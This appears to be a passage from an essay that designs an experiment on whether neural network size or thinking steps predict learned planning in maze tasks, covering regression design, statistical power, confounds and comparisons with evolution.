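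The comparison with habit probably overstates the benefit of planning, because the habitual prey can't react to the predator at all. A model-free prey could store the best move for every combination of its own position and the predator's, since one grid has only about 50,000 of them. Mugan and MacIver gave the habitual prey the planner's successful paths to control for prior knowledge, but this doesn't make it the best possible agent without planning.

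Mugan and MacIver also suggest that planning ability may correlate with absolute brain size, since the computation needed for planning grows exponentially with the number of steps. Their simulation doesn't test this, because they gave the prey its planner and the prey has no brain whose size could vary. The results concern only the benefit of planning.

Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, also supplied the planner but let agents learn when to use it. Each agent could call the planner, which took time, or a fast reactive network trained on only some of the tasks. The agents' use of the reactive network rose roughly in proportion to the share of familiar tasks, and they stopped planning when every task was familiar. They also planned less when planning took longer. Adding a little random noise to their actions raised the share of reactive choices from about 45% to 70%.

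In another experiment, the reactive network kept learning from the planner's actions, and the agents eventually stopped calling the planner. How much planning helps therefore depends on what a network has already learned, as well as on the environment. If an experiment reuses the same levels, agents may benefit from planning at first but from memory later.

### Designing the experiment

**Pressure.** Suppose networks navigate mazes with one-way doors after every fork, so they can't undo a wrong turn. Turning towards the food always works in simple mazes, but in lookahead mazes it leads to a dead end that a network can avoid only by working out where the turn leads. The experimenter sets the pressure to plan by making 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the training mazes lookahead mazes.

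Generating mazes at random would probably produce too few hard ones. Saparov and colleagues define the lookahead of a graph puzzle as the length of the correct path or of the longest wrong one, whichever is shorter. In their random graphs, this was usually only one or two steps, and longer lookaheads became exponentially rarer, so they had to construct graphs deliberately to get an even spread. In the maze experiment, the lookahead mazes in every condition should have the same spread of lookaheads, say from two to eight forks, and training should use new mazes throughout. Otherwise, changing the share of lookahead mazes would also change how hard or how varied the mazes are.

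The next step is to measure how much planning helps on each mixture by comparing an explicit planner with a reactive network whose only inputs are nearby walls and the direction of the food. Suppose the planner solves 98% of all mazes, while the reactive network solves 98% of the simple ones and 50% of those that require lookahead. The planner's advantage is then 48 percentage points times the share of lookahead mazes, or 4.8 points at a share of 10% and 43.2 points at 90%. If the time spent planning reduces reward as much as a 6-point drop in success would, planning in every maze increases reward only when the share is above 12.5%.

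The networks are recurrent and have 0.3, 1.2 or 4.8 million parameters. The sizes differ only in width, so a larger network doesn't also run more layers in sequence. Each network gets 1, 4 or 16 thinking steps before every move. Five pressures, three sizes and three thinking budgets make 45 combinations, or cells. Each cell has 20 random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the mazes, for a total of 900 training runs.

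The test needs many training runs because chance can decide whether a network learns a skill at all. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to add numbers, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen. At many sizes, the networks split into one group that did well and another that did badly. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the proportion of successful runs rose much more gradually. An experimenter with one run per size might have mistaken this gradual rise for a threshold. There was also a real minimum depth, since one-layer networks failed however wide they were.

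The experimenter fixes the planning score before training any networks. For example, a run could count as a planner if editing the represented outcome of a route changes the network's choice as predicted in at least 30% more of the test mazes than a random edit does. A pilot study could set this cut-off. The experimenter also has to fix when to test the network, because the result can depend on it. In the Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, the benefit of thinking steps grew mostly during the first 70 million steps of training. After 200 million steps, it plateaued on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones.

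Every network should be tested on the same mazes, whatever its training mixture. *When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 140 people trained under different conditions and then took the same test. They chose between two spaceships, and two different pairs of ships led to the same two planets. During training, the pair changed on 80% of trials for one group and stayed the same on 80% for the other. In simulations, model-based choice earned more only when the pair changed often, because people then benefit from applying what they learned with one pair to the other. In the test, the pair changed on half the trials for both groups. The group that had trained with frequent changes relied more on model-based choice, by about 0.4 standard deviations.

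### The regression and what it could detect

Because each run either produces a planner or doesn't, a logistic regression is suitable. It predicts the logarithm of the odds that a run produces a planner, where *q* is the probability:

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \beta_0+\beta_P P+\beta_S S+\beta_T T+\beta_{PS}PS+\beta_{PT}PT+\beta_{ST}ST+\beta_{PST}PST$$

*P* is the pressure, running from −2 for a share of 10% to 2 for a share of 90%. *S* is −1, 0 or 1 for the three sizes, and *T* is −1, 0 or 1 for the three thinking budgets. Raising *S* by 1 quadruples the number of parameters, and raising *T* by 1 quadruples the number of thinking steps. The products are interactions, which let the effect of one factor depend on another.

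The effect of pressure may depend on a network's size. Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and output layer of a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, then retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. Most runs never learned the answer format when 5% of the mixture was questions. Only some did at 10%, and all did above 20%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format reliably at 10%. A larger network might likewise learn to plan under weaker pressure, though answering in the right format isn't planning.

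Suppose the maze experiment gives $\beta_P = 0.5$, $\beta_S = 0.1$, $\beta_T = 0.8$ and $\beta_{PT} = 0.2$, and the other coefficients are zero. The regression then predicts these results:

| Lookahead mazes | Parameters | Thinking steps | Runs that produce a planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 million | 4 | 50% |
| 50% | 4.8 million | 4 | 52% |
| 50% | 1.2 million | 16 | 69% |
| 90% | 1.2 million | 4 | 73% |
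| 90% | 1.2 million | 16 | 90% |

In this invented example, quadrupling the number of thinking steps raises the proportion of networks that plan by 19 percentage points, and quadrupling the number of parameters raises it by 2. Because of the interaction, the extra steps help less when few mazes reward them. If 10% of mazes did, the extra steps would raise the proportion only from 27% to 35%.

With 900 runs, the experiment can compare 300 networks of the smallest size with 300 of the largest. If about half of all runs produce planners, the standard error of the difference is

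$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{300}+\frac{0.5\times0.5}{300}}\approx 0.041$$

The experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level if the true difference is about 2.8 standard errors, or 11 percentage points. It would probably miss the effect of size in the example, which is only 5 points between the smallest and largest networks. Comparing two single cells of 20 runs each would require a difference of 44 points for the same chance of detection. Interactions are also harder to detect. To show that the benefit of size depends on the thinking budget, the experiment would need that benefit to differ by about 28 points between the lowest and highest budgets.

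A second regression, using only the runs that produced planners, could predict how many forks ahead each network plans. Size might affect how deeply a network plans without affecting whether it learns to plan, and a single average score would not separate these effects.

### How the experiment could mislead

A larger network may solve more mazes because it has better reactive rules, such as recognizing shapes that usually lead to dead ends, so the success rate can't replace the planning score. Controlling for the success rate in the regression would remove some of the effect the experimenter is looking for, because planning helps networks succeed. A full correction for body size may do the same in primates. It is safer to report success and planning separately.

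Probes may also overestimate planning in large networks. Doubling a network's width gives a probe twice as many activations to read, which may let it decode future turns more accurately even if the wider network plans no more than the narrower one. The experimenter can compress the activations to the same number for every network and subtract the accuracy of a probe on an untrained network of the same size. Since a network may not use what a probe finds, the score should still depend on whether editing the activations changes the network's choice, with the size of each edit scaled to the network's normal activations.

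The 900 runs all use one architecture, so they are independent tests of that architecture but not of networks in general. Biologists have the same problem with related species. Jan_Kulveit and rosehadshar (2023), in *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment*, point out that many animals have hooves because they inherited them from a shared ancestor, so the number of hoofed species is little evidence of how strongly evolution favours hooves. Evidence of that requires hooves to have evolved separately more than once.

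Suppose the experimenter spreads the 900 runs over several architectures to estimate how often networks in general learn to plan. If there are *m* runs for each architecture, and the results within an architecture have a correlation of ρ, the runs are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{900}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With three architectures and a correlation of only 0.05, this is 56. With 30 architectures and 30 runs for each, it is 367. Using more architectures with fewer seeds would therefore give better evidence about networks in general, although it would take much more work to make the planning scores comparable.

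Very strong pressure can make planning harder to learn. If nearly all the mazes require the network to look eight forks ahead, it may never learn to plan, as happened with the deep star graphs. The proportion of planners might then rise from 20% at the lowest pressure to 60% in the middle and fall back to 20% at the highest. A straight line fitted to these results has a slope of zero, so the regression would show no effect of pressure. Adding a *P*² term would capture the curve.

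Mugan and MacIver found a similar peak at moderate clutter, but in their study the payoff from planning was lower at both low and high clutter. In the maze experiment, the payoff keeps rising with the share of lookahead mazes, so a drop in planning at high pressure would have to have another cause, most likely discoverability. To check this, the experimenter could train five extra networks in each cell, or 225 in total, on short lookaheads before longer ones. If these networks learn to plan where the others failed, the others had enough parameters and thinking steps, but their training did not produce the strategy.

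### Which results would support size?

| Result, repeated in several architectures | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Larger networks plan more, whatever their thinking budget | Size as a proxy |
| Networks with more thinking steps plan more, and size makes little difference among networks with the same budget | Serial computation as a proxy |
| Size helps only with many thinking steps, and thinking steps help only in large networks | Neither alone, but possibly a measure that combines them |
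| Pressure or the order of training explains most of the differences | Neither |
| Size or thinking steps help in some architectures and hurt in others | Neither, except within an architecture |

If larger networks plan more after ordinary training, but small networks plan as well as large ones when trained on short lookaheads, then size mainly affects the chance of discovering a strategy. Parameter count would then help to predict which networks plan after ordinary training, but it would be a poor measure of what a network could learn to do.

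A result that isn't statistically significant is not enough to reject size as a proxy for planning capacity. The experimenter should decide in advance how large a difference between the smallest and largest networks would make size a useful proxy, for example 20 percentage points. If the observed difference is 3 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to 11 points, which rules out a useful effect over this range of sizes but not an effect in networks a thousand times larger.

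### Differences between training and evolution

In this experiment, unlike in evolution, pressure can't change the size of a network. An experimenter could imitate evolution more closely by starting with a population of networks of different widths, training each by gradient descent, and letting those with the most reward produce the next generation. The experimenter would also have to penalize size, because extra parameters don't otherwise reduce a network's reward, whereas a brain uses energy even when the animal isn't planning.

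Gradient descent also searches differently from evolution. It calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the training score and adjusts all the parameters together. In evolution, mutations arise at random, and selection acts on their combined effects on survival and reproduction. *Multi-Behavioral Evolved Substrates Through Neuromodulation and Activation Selection* (2026) compared the two kinds of search on the same small network, which had to learn five tasks. A common form of gradient descent succeeded in every run, or in 90% of runs with smaller steps, while an evolutionary search succeeded in 76.7%. How easily a strategy is found can therefore depend on the search method and even its settings, and evolutionary search could do better on a task where small changes give no useful gradient.

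Jan_Kulveit and rosehadshar argue that features that have evolved several times may reveal pressures that also apply to AI systems. They add that convergence always depends on shared starting conditions. Sharks and dolphins developed similar bodies for hunting in water, but both are vertebrates, and invertebrates in the same conditions did not develop that shape. If recurrent networks and transformers both learn to plan under the same pressure, this convergence may depend on their both being trained by gradient descent, so the result might not apply to animals.

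Findings about when planning is useful should transfer from animals to networks better than findings about how easily it arises, because usefulness depends less on how an agent acquired its abilities. If moderate clutter makes planning useful for prey with a certain speed and field of view, it does so whether the prey evolved or was trained by gradient descent. But the usefulness of planning doesn't determine whether evolution or training will produce it, or how large a brain or network it requires.
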